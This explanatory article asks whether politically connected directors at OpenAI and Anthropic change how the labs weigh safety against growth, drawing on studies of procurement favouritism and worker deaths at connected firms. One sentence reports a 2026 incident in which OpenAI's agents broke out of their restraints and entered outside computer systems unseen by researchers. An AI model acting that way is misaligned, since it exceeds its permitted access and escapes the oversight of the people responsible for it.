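# Do politically connected directors change how frontier AI labs trade off safety and growth?

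## What a politically connected director is, and why AI labs appoint them

A politically connected director is a company board member who has held senior elected, appointed or military office, or has close ties to people who hold it. Since 2024 such directors have joined the boards of frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Economists have studied how connected directors affect a company's contracts, dealings with regulators and accounts. Nobody has yet measured how they affect safety at an AI lab, so any answer has to rely on evidence from other industries and the labs' own short records.

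A lab's directors might have to decide whether to delay a new model when a rival will release next week, but their own testers want six more weeks because the model did something in a trial that they cannot explain. A director who used to run an intelligence agency or worked in the White House could make a delay more or less likely. A former intelligence chief may take seriously an attack that a software investor would dismiss, and has practice in questioning people who would rather not answer. The same person may also believe that the federal government will forgive a mistake, or that falling behind China is the bigger danger.

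### What a board decides

A board hires and can fire the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest spending, and oversees risk. Managers run the company, while directors meet a few times a year, depend heavily on what managers tell them, and hand detailed work to committees. An independent director does not work for the company and has no significant business or family tie to its management; stock exchanges set the exact tests. A politically connected director, such as a retired general, can pass those tests.

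Safety oversight means that the board learns about serious risks from the company's models and, where needed, delays, limits or stops their development or release. It conflicts with growth most openly over release dates, because a delay gives testers more time but can lose customers to rivals. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that a board committee at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has the final say on whether a new model is released.

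The contest over staff and computing power is harder to see from outside. Engineers can use a chip to train the next model, serve paying customers or test the current model for dangerous behaviour, but not for all of these at once. Computing power is also a large expense. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term terms and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. It had also signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company with those bills has a strong reason to keep selling. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its safety policy's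 definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which triggers extra safety rules. In a further amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

Military contracts bring revenue and goodwill, and also bring uses of the technology that a lab may want to refuse. Disclosing an incident promptly helps other companies and regulators prepare, but it gives litigants and competitors information they can use against the lab. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

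A bad enough safety failure would drive away a lab's customers, but over a single quarter or release cycle, safety and growth often conflict. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the company's duty as a public benefit corporation. It must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much of one to give up for another, so the directors must judge. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for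 safety. If he is right, pressure from the share sale was affecting how the company described itself before it had any public shareholders.

### Four kinds of connection

Studies of connected firms often lump together people who have quite different things to offer.

Former elected politicians know the people who write laws and budgets, and they usually carry a party label, so their value to a company can change suddenly with an election. None of the OpenAI and Anthropic appointees in the table below is a former elected politician, so findings about ex-senators apply only loosely to these labs.

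Former appointed officials and regulators know from the inside what an agency's inspectors look for, who signs off, and which deadlines are real. Two examples are Chris Liddell and Paul Christiano. Liddell was a deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term, and when Anthropic put him on its board, it also listed his years as chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. Christiano headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, noted. He is a researcher on keeping AI systems under human control and had worked at OpenAI before his government role. A dataset with a single column for "former official" would not distinguish Liddell's business background from Christiano's research background.

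Retired senior officers bring knowledge of security and of how the armed forces buy things, and perhaps habits of discipline. Paul Nakasone, the retired general who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, is the clearest example at a lab. Most studies of ex-military directors count any military service, so they treat a lieutenant who left after three years the same as a four-star general. Some people fit more than one category. Dan Driscoll held a civilian appointment as Secretary of the Army, but OpenAI also cited his military service when it made him an adviser.

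A company can build political ties by donating to campaigns or hiring a lobbying firm, without putting a former official on its board. A director, unlike a donation recipient or a lobbyist, gets a vote on release dates and a right to see internal risk reports, and owes legal duties to the company. So a finding that companies get lighter penalties when they lobby, for example, may be true and important without being evidence about directors.

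### Connected people at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table covers former public officials whom the two labs took on between June 2024 and November 2026. It excludes Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, so it supports no conclusions about their boards. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) identifies SpaceX as the owner of xAI.

The directors' entries draw on Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). The others draw on company announcements, including Anthropic's (2026) on Ben Bernanke, and on Constantin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026).

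| Lab | Person | Position | Former public post | Joined or named | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | Director | Head of the NSA and US Cyber Command; retired Army general | June 2024 | SSC |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | Director of the nonprofit parent | Head of safety, Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 9 September 2026 | SSC |
| OpenAI | Dan Driscoll | Adviser, not a director | Secretary of the Army | 2 November 2026 | None |
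| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | Director | Deputy White House chief of staff | 13 February 2026 | None named in the announcement |
| Anthropic | Ben Bernanke | Trustee, not a director | Chair of the Federal Reserve | 9 July 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Executive, not a director; earlier a trustee | Justice, California Supreme Court | August 2026 | None |

Only three of the six sit on a board. At OpenAI, both connected directors joined the committee that can hold back a model, which gives them about as direct a role in trading off safety and growth as a director can have. Liddell can influence Anthropic's decisions only through the full board, where he is one of several directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven seats in October 2026, one of them vacant, with the chief executive able to break ties.

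The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, are a separate case. They advise the board and the company's leaders, as Anthropic explained when Richard Fontaine became a trustee. They also elect a majority of the board, so they can change who makes decisions, but they have no vote on whether to release a particular model.

The trust also shows that who counts as politically connected depends on the definition. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees in October 2026. Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve, counts under any definition. The other three might count only under a broad one. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence,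 and Neil Buddy Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

### Why the labs appoint them

Companies say they appoint these directors for their expertise. When Nakasone joined, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to his experience in cybersecurity, and Senator Mark Warner, who then headed the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that Nakasone also had a realistic view of competition with China. Labs do need such expertise, because they hold models that other governments would like to steal, and few people have defended anything against a foreign intelligence service. KPMG's *From military service to board service*, a guide for companies considering retired generals and admirals, makes the same case for business at large, citing cyber threats, geopolitics and experience of crises. It also reports that 56 percent of the retired generals and admirals on the boards of S&P 500 companies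 held four-star rank, which only a small minority of generals and admirals ever reach. Crisis experience alone doesn't explain that share, since plenty of two-star officers have it too. Companies may favour four-star officers because they ran larger organisations, but their standing and contacts probably count too.

Reputation is another motive. Axios described the Nakasone appointment as part of an effort to convince sceptics that OpenAI was taking safety seriously. At the time, former senior employees were accusing the company of putting speed first, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead its long-term safety work. Appointing a well-known director is a fairly easy way to answer that charge if the company changes nothing else.

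Access to government is another possible reason to appoint these directors, though no company gives it as its reason for filling a board seat. The labs have been more open about it when filling other roles. OpenAI asked Driscoll to work with leaders across governments and to help its own teams understand what national security institutions need. Anthropic made Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer while it was in dispute with the Pentagon and fighting over export controls, as Constantin reported. If a lab can get access by hiring an adviser or an executive, it has less need to use a board seat for it. That supports the expertise explanation for the directors, but only slightly, because a director may get access that an adviser cannot.

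Christiano's case fits none of these motives neatly. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by externally verifiable behaviour and results. That is a sensible standard for connected directors too, because a company's stated reason for an appointment is weak evidence of what the director will do.

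### Can the make-up of a board change safety at all?

Asking about ex-generals on boards matters only if boards affect safety, and the best evidence that they do comes from ordinary workplaces. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang summarised their study in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards, and only independent directors on their audit, pay and nominating committees. Some companies had to change their boards and others did not, which is useful to researchers because the pressure to change came from the exchanges and not from a company's own view of safety.

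Guo and Wang compared the two groups before and after the rule, using data from 1996 to 2008. The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start with 5.00 injuries per 100 workers, and that the rate falls to 4.10 at the companies that had to change and to 4.55 at the others. The general trend accounts for a fall of 0.45, so the estimated effect of the rule is

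(4.10 − 5.00) − (4.55 − 5.00) = −0.45,

or 9 percent of the starting rate. Nine percent is what Guo and Wang found for injuries and illnesses, relative to the sample average. The likelihood that a workplace violated federal safety standards fell by 17 percent, again relative to the average. That is a proportion and not a number of percentage points: if 20 in 100 workplaces had a violation before, about 17 would have one after. The estimates hold only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which nobody can check directly.

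The companies that had to change also spent more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets. These are plausible ways for a board to affect workplace safety. Guo and Wang's explanation is that managers tend to underinvest in safety, and that independent directors have reason to correct them because their careers depend more on shareholders' approval. In line with this, the gains were larger where lawsuits and press coverage posed more of a threat, and they appeared mainly at companies with above-median ownership by long-term, employee-friendly institutions.

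Guo and Wang's study shows that changing who sits on a board can change safety in a setting where employers record injuries every year, but it does not show that politically connected directors would have the same effect at AI labs. A retired general's next post may depend as much on standing in Washington as on shareholders. Guo and Wang also found a smaller effect where companies faced more competition, which they interpreted as a sign that competition already limits underinvestment in safety, whereas the usual complaint about AI labs is that competition pushes them to release too soon. Ownership also differs. Under the structure in its S-1, Anthropic's founders would control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the company would count as a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from the majority-independence rule.

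### How researchers try to isolate the effect

Without an outside shock like the 2003 rules, the main obstacle to measuring a director's effect is selection, because companies that appoint connected directors may already have differed from other companies. A lab that has decided to sell to the military is more likely to recruit a general, and its military sales would probably have grown without one. Selection can also make a director look harmful. If a company that expects an investigation hires a former regulator, the hire will seem to have caused the penalties that follow. Christiano joined OpenAI during a row over its agents' misbehaviour. If incidents become rarer, he may be part of the reason, or the company may simply have fixed the faults that caused the row.

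A within-firm estimate removes part of the problem by comparing a company with itself, before and after it gains or loses a connection. In its simplest form the researcher fits

outcome = the firm's usual level + the year's general level + *b* × connection + noise,

where "connection" is 1 in years when the firm has a connected director and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the estimated effect. Anything stable about the firm, such as its industry or its founders' temperament, goes into the firm's usual level and drops out of the comparison. Whatever changed at about the same time as the appointment does not drop out, and at AI labs nearly everything changes at once. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1,382 million to $16,956 million in the year to September 2026, by Rijo's account, and Liddell arrived in the middle of that. At OpenAI, two months before Christiano, the heads of the banks Nubank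 and BNY joined both the nonprofit and the for-profit board, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read as preparation for a share sale. A before-and-after comparison around September 2026 would pick up the bankers along with the safety researcher.

Other studies turn to the stock market. An abnormal return is the part of a share-price move that general market movements do not explain:

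abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return),

where *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moves with the market. If a share normally rises 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent (so *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2), and it rises 3 percent on such a day, the abnormal return is 1.8 percent. When a company announces on that day that a former official is joining its board, and no other news about it comes out, the 1.8 percent is a rough measure of what investors think the appointment is worth. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when Nakasone, Liddell and Christiano joined, so nobody can run the calculation for them. Even where the calculation is possible, it measures expected profit. Investors might bid up a share because they expect a retired general to catch problems early, or because they expect regulators to go easier on the company, and the price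 would rise either way.

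## Government contracts after the 1994 US election and after military hires

Contracts are one benefit of political connections that researchers can check directly, because governments publish what they buy and from whom. In November 1994 the Republicans took the House of Representatives and the Senate from the Democrats, while Bill Clinton, a Democrat, remained president. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, used that change to compare publicly traded US companies whose boards had ties to the Republicans with those whose boards had ties to the Democrats.

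To do this, they had to classify boards as Republican or Democratic. *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (2009), by the same three economists, had already done so for S&P 500 companies, using hand-collected data on directors' political ties. *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors* (Wang, 2014) says these ties came from a director's career: a job in the federal government, military service or a seat in Congress. On that definition, 153 of the S&P 500 companies had at least one connected director in 2000. Party labels suit former senators better than retired generals, who may have served under presidents of both parties.

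The 1994 election is a good test because voters, not the companies, decided when power would change hands. It also avoids much of the selection problem. Companies tied to the winners and companies tied to the losers both had connected directors, so whatever leads a company to appoint one should be present in both groups. Goldman and colleagues found a large and statistically significant increase in contracts for companies tied to the winners, and a large and significant decrease for those tied to the losers. If connected companies were simply better at selling to the government, both groups should have kept doing well.

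The result held with controls for industry and several other company characteristics. The industry control is needed because a Republican majority might spend more on missiles, and missile makers might have more Republicans on their boards. Their contracts could then have grown without any help from a director. Comparing companies within an industry removes most of this problem, but two companies in the same industry can sell different products, and the new committee chairs may have wanted only one of them. The size of Congress's apparent influence is also a little surprising, because federal agencies choose the suppliers and still answered to Clinton. Any influence probably came through budgets, hearings and officials' wish to stay on good terms with the people who fund them.

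Close elections give a cleaner comparison. When a few thousand votes decide who becomes governor of a US state, the result is nearly random, so companies with ties to the winner should resemble companies with ties to the loser. In *Political Connections and Firm Value*, Do, Lee and Nguyen found that companies whose directors had social ties to the winner later received significantly more state contracts and rose in value. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016), where Nguyen taught, put the gap in value at 4.1 percent, or $212 million for the average company in a sample of 516. These directors knew a sitting governor but had not necessarily held office, so the study is stronger evidence about access than about former officials.

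Investors seem to expect politically connected directors to benefit companies. Goldman and colleagues (2009) found positive abnormal stock returns after companies announced that they were nominating a connected director. They also found that companies tied to Republicans gained value after George W. Bush won the 2000 election, while those tied to Democrats lost value. PLANSPONSOR's *Political "Connections"* reported that both changes were nearly 3 percent over seven days.

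### Former military personnel and defence contracts

Evidence about directors' party ties applies poorly to Paul Nakasone, whose career was in the Army and the NSA. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) is closer to his case, although its data exclude the United States. It covers 270,143 contracts that 27 governments in Europe, Australia and Canada awarded between 2009 and 2017, and matches them to the careers of the winning firms' directors and managers. The mean contract was worth about $742,000, but half were worth less than about $55,000.

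Their main model has the form

log(contract value) = *b* × connection + firm traits + industry + year + awarding country + noise,

where "connection" is 1 if anyone on the firm's board or in its management used to work for the government that awarded the contract. The firm traits include size, profitability and research spending, all from the year before. Across all contracts, a connected firm's were worth 31.3 percent more.

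For defence contracts, the three researchers looked at former members of the awarding country's armed forces instead of former government employees. They estimated that firms with such a person had contracts 39.6 percent larger than those of otherwise similar firms without one. The difference was 87.6 percent for firms with high-ranking former officers and 26.2 percent for firms with lower-ranking ones.

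Outside defence, ex-military personnel had no relationship with contract size. This counts against the idea that firms with former soldiers are just bigger or better run, because they should then win larger contracts of every kind. It is weaker evidence against selection within defence, because the model compares different firms rather than the same firm before and after a hire. A shipbuilder, for example, is more likely than a boot maker to hire an admiral, and its contracts are larger because ships cost more.

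Cumming and colleagues looked for changes within firms by studying cases in which a connected person died or retired after the age of 65. Those firms became less likely to win any contract, and the drop was larger at firms that started with no more than two connected people. A death is about as close to a random loss of a connection as researchers can get, but a company can anticipate a retirement. The test covers every kind of former government employee and measures only whether a firm won a contract, so it supports the 40 percent figure indirectly.

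That figure is also hard to apply to boards because the study pools directors with managers. It counts a retired colonel who runs a firm's sales to the army the same as one who attends six board meetings a year, though the two probably affect sales differently.

### The surge in spending after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock to American defence contracting that no company had planned for. The Pentagon's spending on contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion in 2003, the first year whose budget took account of the attacks and the war in Afghanistan. In an early draft of *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2015) compared what connected and unconnected firms received in fiscal year 2003 with what they had received in 2001. They did this separately for connections through boards, lobbying and campaign donations. A firm had a board connection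 if one of its directors had worked in the armed forces, or had sat on another company's board with someone who had.

The published version, Ağca and Igan (2023), is more cautious, and the results moved between the two.

| Type of connection | Ağca and Igan, 2015 draft | Ağca and Igan, 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Defence contracts 93 percent larger after the attacks, against 5 percent for firms without a connection | Evidence similar to that for lobbying |
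| Lobbying | 92 percent larger than for firms that did not lobby | About one third larger than for firms that did not lobby |
| Campaign donations | No robust effect | Evidence similar to that for lobbying |

The 93 percent is the only figure here specifically about boards, and it is fragile, partly because fewer than 1 percent of the defence contractors in the draft had a board connection. In the draft Ağca and Igan argued that connections led to contracts, but in the article they accept that their data cannot identify a causal link. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but the lobbying estimate fell from 92 percent to about a third, which suggests that the size of the effects depends heavily on how one sets up the comparison.

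The extra money went primarily to firms with limited ability to support the Pentagon's efforts efficiently, and it appeared mainly where contracts received less scrutiny. If connected firms had won more because they could expand production quickly, the more capable firms should have gained most. Ağca and Igan conclude that political connections explain the pattern better than merit, "mainly, but not exclusively". In the working-paper version, *The Lion's Share* (2022), they also said they could not rule out information-sharing, in which a connected firm learns sooner what the buyer needs. They report the pattern for politically connected firms as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about board connections alone.

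A contract can receive little scrutiny without anyone breaking a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*, US agencies may skip open competition for reasons that include having only one responsible supplier, an urgent need, or national security, though officials must usually justify the choice in writing. Frontier AI could fit several of these exceptions, since only a few companies make it and the Pentagon regards it as urgent. If the pattern after 2001 carries over, a connection would matter most in this kind of purchase.

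*Bringing home the bacon* (Wasson and Quinn, 2023) also found different results for boards and lobbying, using more recent US data. Wasson and Quinn collected the government experience of S&P 500 directors by hand for 2017 to 2020. Companies with former officials on their boards secured more federal contracts, both in dollars and as a share of revenue, with significant industry differences in health care and finance. Lobbying was unrelated to ordinary contracts, but both lobbying and having former officials on the board were associated with more COVID-related contracts. Together with the post-2001 results, this might mean that lobbying helps companies win contracts mostly when the government has to spend a lot of money quickly, while directors help at other times too. Two studies with different methods are weak evidence for this.

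Wasson and Quinn conclude that former officials increase contracts, but the same pattern could come from which companies choose to hire them. *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) measured political risk from transcripts of companies' calls with investors and found that companies facing more of it were significantly more likely to appoint connected directors. So a change in a company's dealings with the government may lead to the appointment.

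### Favouritism or useful knowledge

Even if the effect on contracts is real, it could arise without favouritism. The main US rulebook for federal purchasing runs to thousands of pages, and someone who has worked under it knows how to write a bid that an official can accept. In 1991 the aircraft maker Northrop nominated two directors, a retired general who had commanded the Strategic Air Command and a former congressman who had been the senior Republican on the defence appropriations subcommittee. They had the experience and knowledge that Northrop's chief executive praised, but they also knew the people who would be deciding on Northrop's aircraft.

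Wang, who recounts the Northrop case, makes the best empirical argument for the benign reading. He took 96 listed companies from among the 500 largest Pentagon contractors of 2008 and calculated how much more they earned than they should have:

excess return = contractor's return on assets − return on assets of a similar firm,

where the similar firm is in the same industry and of about the same size, but not a large contractor. If connections let companies overcharge the taxpayer, excess returns should be higher at connected firms. They were lower. Firms with at least one connected director had an average excess return of 1 percent, against 4 percent for firms with none. The gap stayed at about 3 percentage points after Wang controlled for size, industry concentration and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. It was about 4 points among firms that got at least a quarter of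 their revenue from the Pentagon.

Wang's explanation is that connected directors know what regulators will not tolerate and keep the company from pursuing profits that would prompt an investigation. This would be good news for safety oversight, because directors would be giving up income to reduce a risk. But Wang's data do not establish this. Returns would also be low if inefficient firms were winning contracts through influence, which is close to what Ağca and Igan found. Only 54 of the 276 yearly observations came from firms without a connected director, and those firms had about a third of the assets of the connected ones. Wang also recorded each board only once, in 2008, so he could not see what happened to profits when a connected director joined.

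Elections help to separate the two readings. A former congressman knows as much about purchasing rules the day after an election as the day before, so if knowledge alone explained the results, contracts should not have moved with party control in 1994. Knowledge could still explain the shift if Republicans knew better what the new majority wanted to buy, but that kind of knowledge is fairly close to access.

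The evidence on rank supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. A mid-level officer who has managed a weapons programme often knows more about the details of buying than a four-star general does. Cumming and colleagues found the largest gains at the highest ranks, which we would not expect if firms were paying for detailed knowledge. Generals do have a broader view of what a service will need, though, and that could be valuable too. The same study found that connections mattered far less where government worked well. The effect on contract value fell from 63.4 percent to 9.2 percent with an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries) in government effectiveness. Cumming and colleagues partly attribute such differences to simpler procedures, which make inside knowledge less useful, so this result doesn't rule out knowledge as the explanation.

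*Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* (Brugués, Brugués and Giambra, 2020) uses data from Ecuador that are better suited to the purpose. Firms that formed links with the bureaucracy became more likely to win contracts, and connected firms charged higher prices and were less efficient than unconnected ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that connected firms win because they understand the buyer's needs, since that knowledge should make their products better or cheaper. However, Ecuador's bureaucracy is very different from the Pentagon, and a link with the bureaucracy need not be a board seat.

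To settle the question for the United States, researchers would need to follow contracts after the award and record whether connected firms delivered late, went over budget or supplied products that did not work. They could also compare generals who join a company that sells to their old service with generals who join one that sells to a different service. General knowledge of military purchasing should help in both cases, while personal contacts should help mostly in the first. On the evidence so far, access seems to explain more of the contract gains than knowledge does, but knowledge may still be useful in a boardroom. For example, Nakasone's understanding of how foreign intelligence services operate could improve OpenAI's security even if it never wins the company a contract.

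### When power changes hands

The companies on the losing side in 1994 had appointed people with political ties, as their rivals had, but their contracts fell because voters had changed the majority. Straub (2014), in *Political Firms, Public Procurement, and the Democratization Process*, documented a harsher case in Paraguay, where the Colorado Party lost power in 2008 after 61 years. Using data on every public purchase from 2004 to 2011, he found that the firms closest to the old leadership were punished. *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen’s Favoritism for Friends’ Firms* argues that firms may also stop benefiting from a friendship with a politician who moves to higher office.

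AI companies already face this risk. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal, warned in April that a Democratic Congress could investigate companies working on the Trump administration's most prominent programmes, including AI, and that a Democratic president could use the purchasing system against them from 2029. Chris Liddell's years in a Republican White House could therefore help Anthropic under one president and hurt it under the next. Nakasone's connection looks more durable because it comes from a military career, but the studies of party ties cannot show that it is.

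Companies may respond by trying to look agreeable to whoever is in office. *Ideological Customer Capital Measurement and Asset Pricing Implications*, a 2026 paper on US federal contracts, finds that a firm's procurement revenue depends significantly on its ideological alignment with the government, including its political leaning and its exposure to China. An AI lab's public position on surveillance or autonomous weapons could affect its sales in the same way. Anthropic lost Pentagon work in a dispute over how the department may use its models, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

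The more a company sells to the government, the more revenue it risks by refusing a government request. In Wang's sample, connected contractors drew 22 percent of their revenue from the Pentagon and unconnected ones 9 percent. Cumming and colleagues found that in richer countries the contracts firms won through connections lowered the value of local firms, and they suggest that one reason is exposure to government pressure. At Anthropic's revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a 9 percent share would be worth about $1.5 billion a quarter and a 22 percent share about $3.7 billion. These percentages come from defence contractors, not Anthropic, but a board with the larger sum at stake would find it harder to tell the Pentagon that a model is not safe enough for its planned use.

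## Worker deaths and safety enforcement at connected firms

Regulatory leniency might make a politically connected company less safe, though winning more contracts does not in itself do so. If regulators treat a connected company more leniently than a similar unconnected one, by inspecting it less often, recording fewer violations or imposing smaller penalties, it has less reason to spend money on safety. To show that this harms people, researchers have to establish that connected companies get leniency and that they become more dangerous as a result. The evidence for leniency is fairly good, but the evidence for danger comes mainly from one study of Chinese companies.

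### Deaths at Chinese companies in hazardous industries

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 276 publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected in a given year if its chairman, vice-chairman, chief executive or a deputy chief executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or a provincial or national official of at least equal rank. They left out lower-ranking officials, who might not have outranked the workplace safety authorities. Companies counted as connected in fewer than 9 percent of the yearly observations, and over 90 percent of the connected executives came from city government.

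Fisman and Wang took death figures from companies' own reports and checked them against the national work safety regulator's records. Construction companies did not have to publish deaths among contract workers, so for those companies they used a ministry's accident records. Where they found neither company nor government data, they searched newspapers. They started in 2008 because China tightened its reporting rules that year. The share of companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold from 2007 to 2008, presumably because many had been leaving deaths out.

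Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is about one death every 14 months at the connected rate and about one every four years at the unconnected rate.

The first rate is 3.5 times the second, but not all of the gap is due to connections. Connected companies were larger, had more state ownership, and were more common in construction and coal mining. To allow for such differences, Fisman and Wang fitted

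death rate = *b* × connection + firm traits + industry + province + year + noise,

where the firm traits include sales, profitability, investment and state ownership. They estimated *b* at 0.048 deaths per 1,000 employees. Adding that to the average for unconnected companies gives a ratio of

(0.024 + 0.048) ÷ 0.024 = 3.0.

They also looked only at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period. These companies were more dangerous to begin with, at 0.039 deaths per 1,000 in their unconnected years, so a gap of almost the same size gives a smaller ratio:

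(0.039 + 0.050) ÷ 0.039 = 2.3.

The paper therefore describes the death rate at connected firms as two to three times as high. With 10,000 workers, a gap of 0.048 means about five extra deaths in ten years. The within-firm estimate was slightly larger, at 0.063, so stable differences between companies, such as a mine with difficult geology, do not explain the result.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Fisman and Wang (2013) put the death rate at connected companies at five times that of unconnected ones. The draft covered only 2008 to 2011, and its raw rates were much higher than the later version's, at 0.52 per 1,000 for connected companies and 0.09 for unconnected ones. For the later version, the two economists capped the most extreme 1 percent of companies' yearly death rates at 0.366. The draft's average for connected companies is above that cap, so a few disastrous years must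 account for much of it. The later figure is a better guide to an ordinary year, but capping also gives less weight to rare disasters, which are what many people fear most from AI.

### Why connected companies might be more dangerous

Fisman and Wang explain the deaths with a simple model of a regulator who weighs the cost of an inspection against the damage that an accident would do to his own career. The model has two periods. A company that skimps on safety has a probability *p* of a fatal accident in each, and if one happens in the first period, the scrutiny that follows prevents another in the second. The chance of an accident is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). Inspecting is worthwhile for the regulator when

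*r* × *p*(2 − *p*) × *D* > *a*,

where *r* is the probability that the company skimps, *D* is the career damage from an accident, and *a* is the cost of inspecting. Connected companies cost more to inspect because their executives can make trouble for the regulator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.1 and *D* is 100. An inspection saves the regulator only 19, even if the company is certain to skimp on safety. If he loses 5 by inspecting an unconnected company and 25 by inspecting a connected one, he will sometimes inspect the unconnected company but never the connected one, which can skimp without fear of inspection. If *D* doubles, an inspection saves him up to 38, so he has reason to inspect both.

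To test whether regulators were more lenient with connected companies, Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations, because companies did not have to disclose them. Their sample was the companies that were connected in some years and not in others.

| | Unconnected years | Connected years |
|---|---|---|
| Major violation reported, years without a death | 4.6 percent | 0 percent |
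| Major violation reported, years with a death | 16.0 percent | 15.8 percent |

The second row shows no such gap, so connections seem to protect companies before anyone has died, when an inspection might still prevent a death, rather than after an accident. However, the first row rests on very few cases. Its percentages work out to eight reports in 173 unconnected years and none in 64 connected years, where the unconnected rate would have produced about three. A gap like that would arise by chance about one time in nine. A missing report could also mean that inspectors came and let the company off, or that newspapers did not cover the case.

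Former officials' companies had a return on assets 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points higher than that of unconnected companies, which is evidence against the idea that the former officials were just bad managers. Spending less on safety could explain part of the difference, since the government required chemical companies to set aside about 0.7 percent of revenue for safety, and construction companies 2 percent of costs. The violations also don't fit the idea that former officials were simply reckless, because reckless managers under normal inspection should have more violations.

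The best evidence for the regulator's role comes from a change in how China promoted its officials. From 2005, provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to safety regulators and other local officials who missed their safety targets. In the model, this raises *D*. In provinces that adopted a rule during the study, the death rate at connected companies fell from 0.166 to 0.027 per 1,000 employees, while at unconnected companies it fell only from 0.025 to 0.017. With the usual controls, the gap nearly disappeared. A rule about officials' careers should not have had this effect if connected companies had simply been doing more dangerous work. However, provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, and few of the companies in them were connected.

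Fisman and Wang also followed what happened after fatal accidents, which seem to destroy much of a connection's value. Over the next 30 trading days, the shares of connected companies fell by almost 9 percent relative to those of unconnected companies, and in the following year the connected companies' extra profit disappeared. Of the connected companies, 45 percent still had a connection the year after a fatal accident, compared with 64 percent after a year without a fatal accident.

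The fall in share prices also counts against one form of selection, in which companies hire former officials to manage the fallout from accidents they expect. In that case, investors should have reacted less to accidents at connected companies. The share prices do not rule out a second form, in which a company hires a former vice-mayor to get permits for a dangerous new plant and people later die there, because investors could still be surprised by the accident.

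The departures may also inflate the within-firm estimate. If an unusually bad year drives out the connected executive, the next year will probably look safer whoever is in charge, because ordinary years usually follow bad ones. This cannot explain the whole estimate, since the 2013 draft found that death rates also rose when a connected executive arrived.

In 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its political connection after a fatal accident, the connected executives moved to other senior posts. Career concerns, which Guo and Wang credited for independent directors' attention to safety, are a weak incentive for executives who can find another good job after a fatal accident.

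### Political influence and safety in US mines

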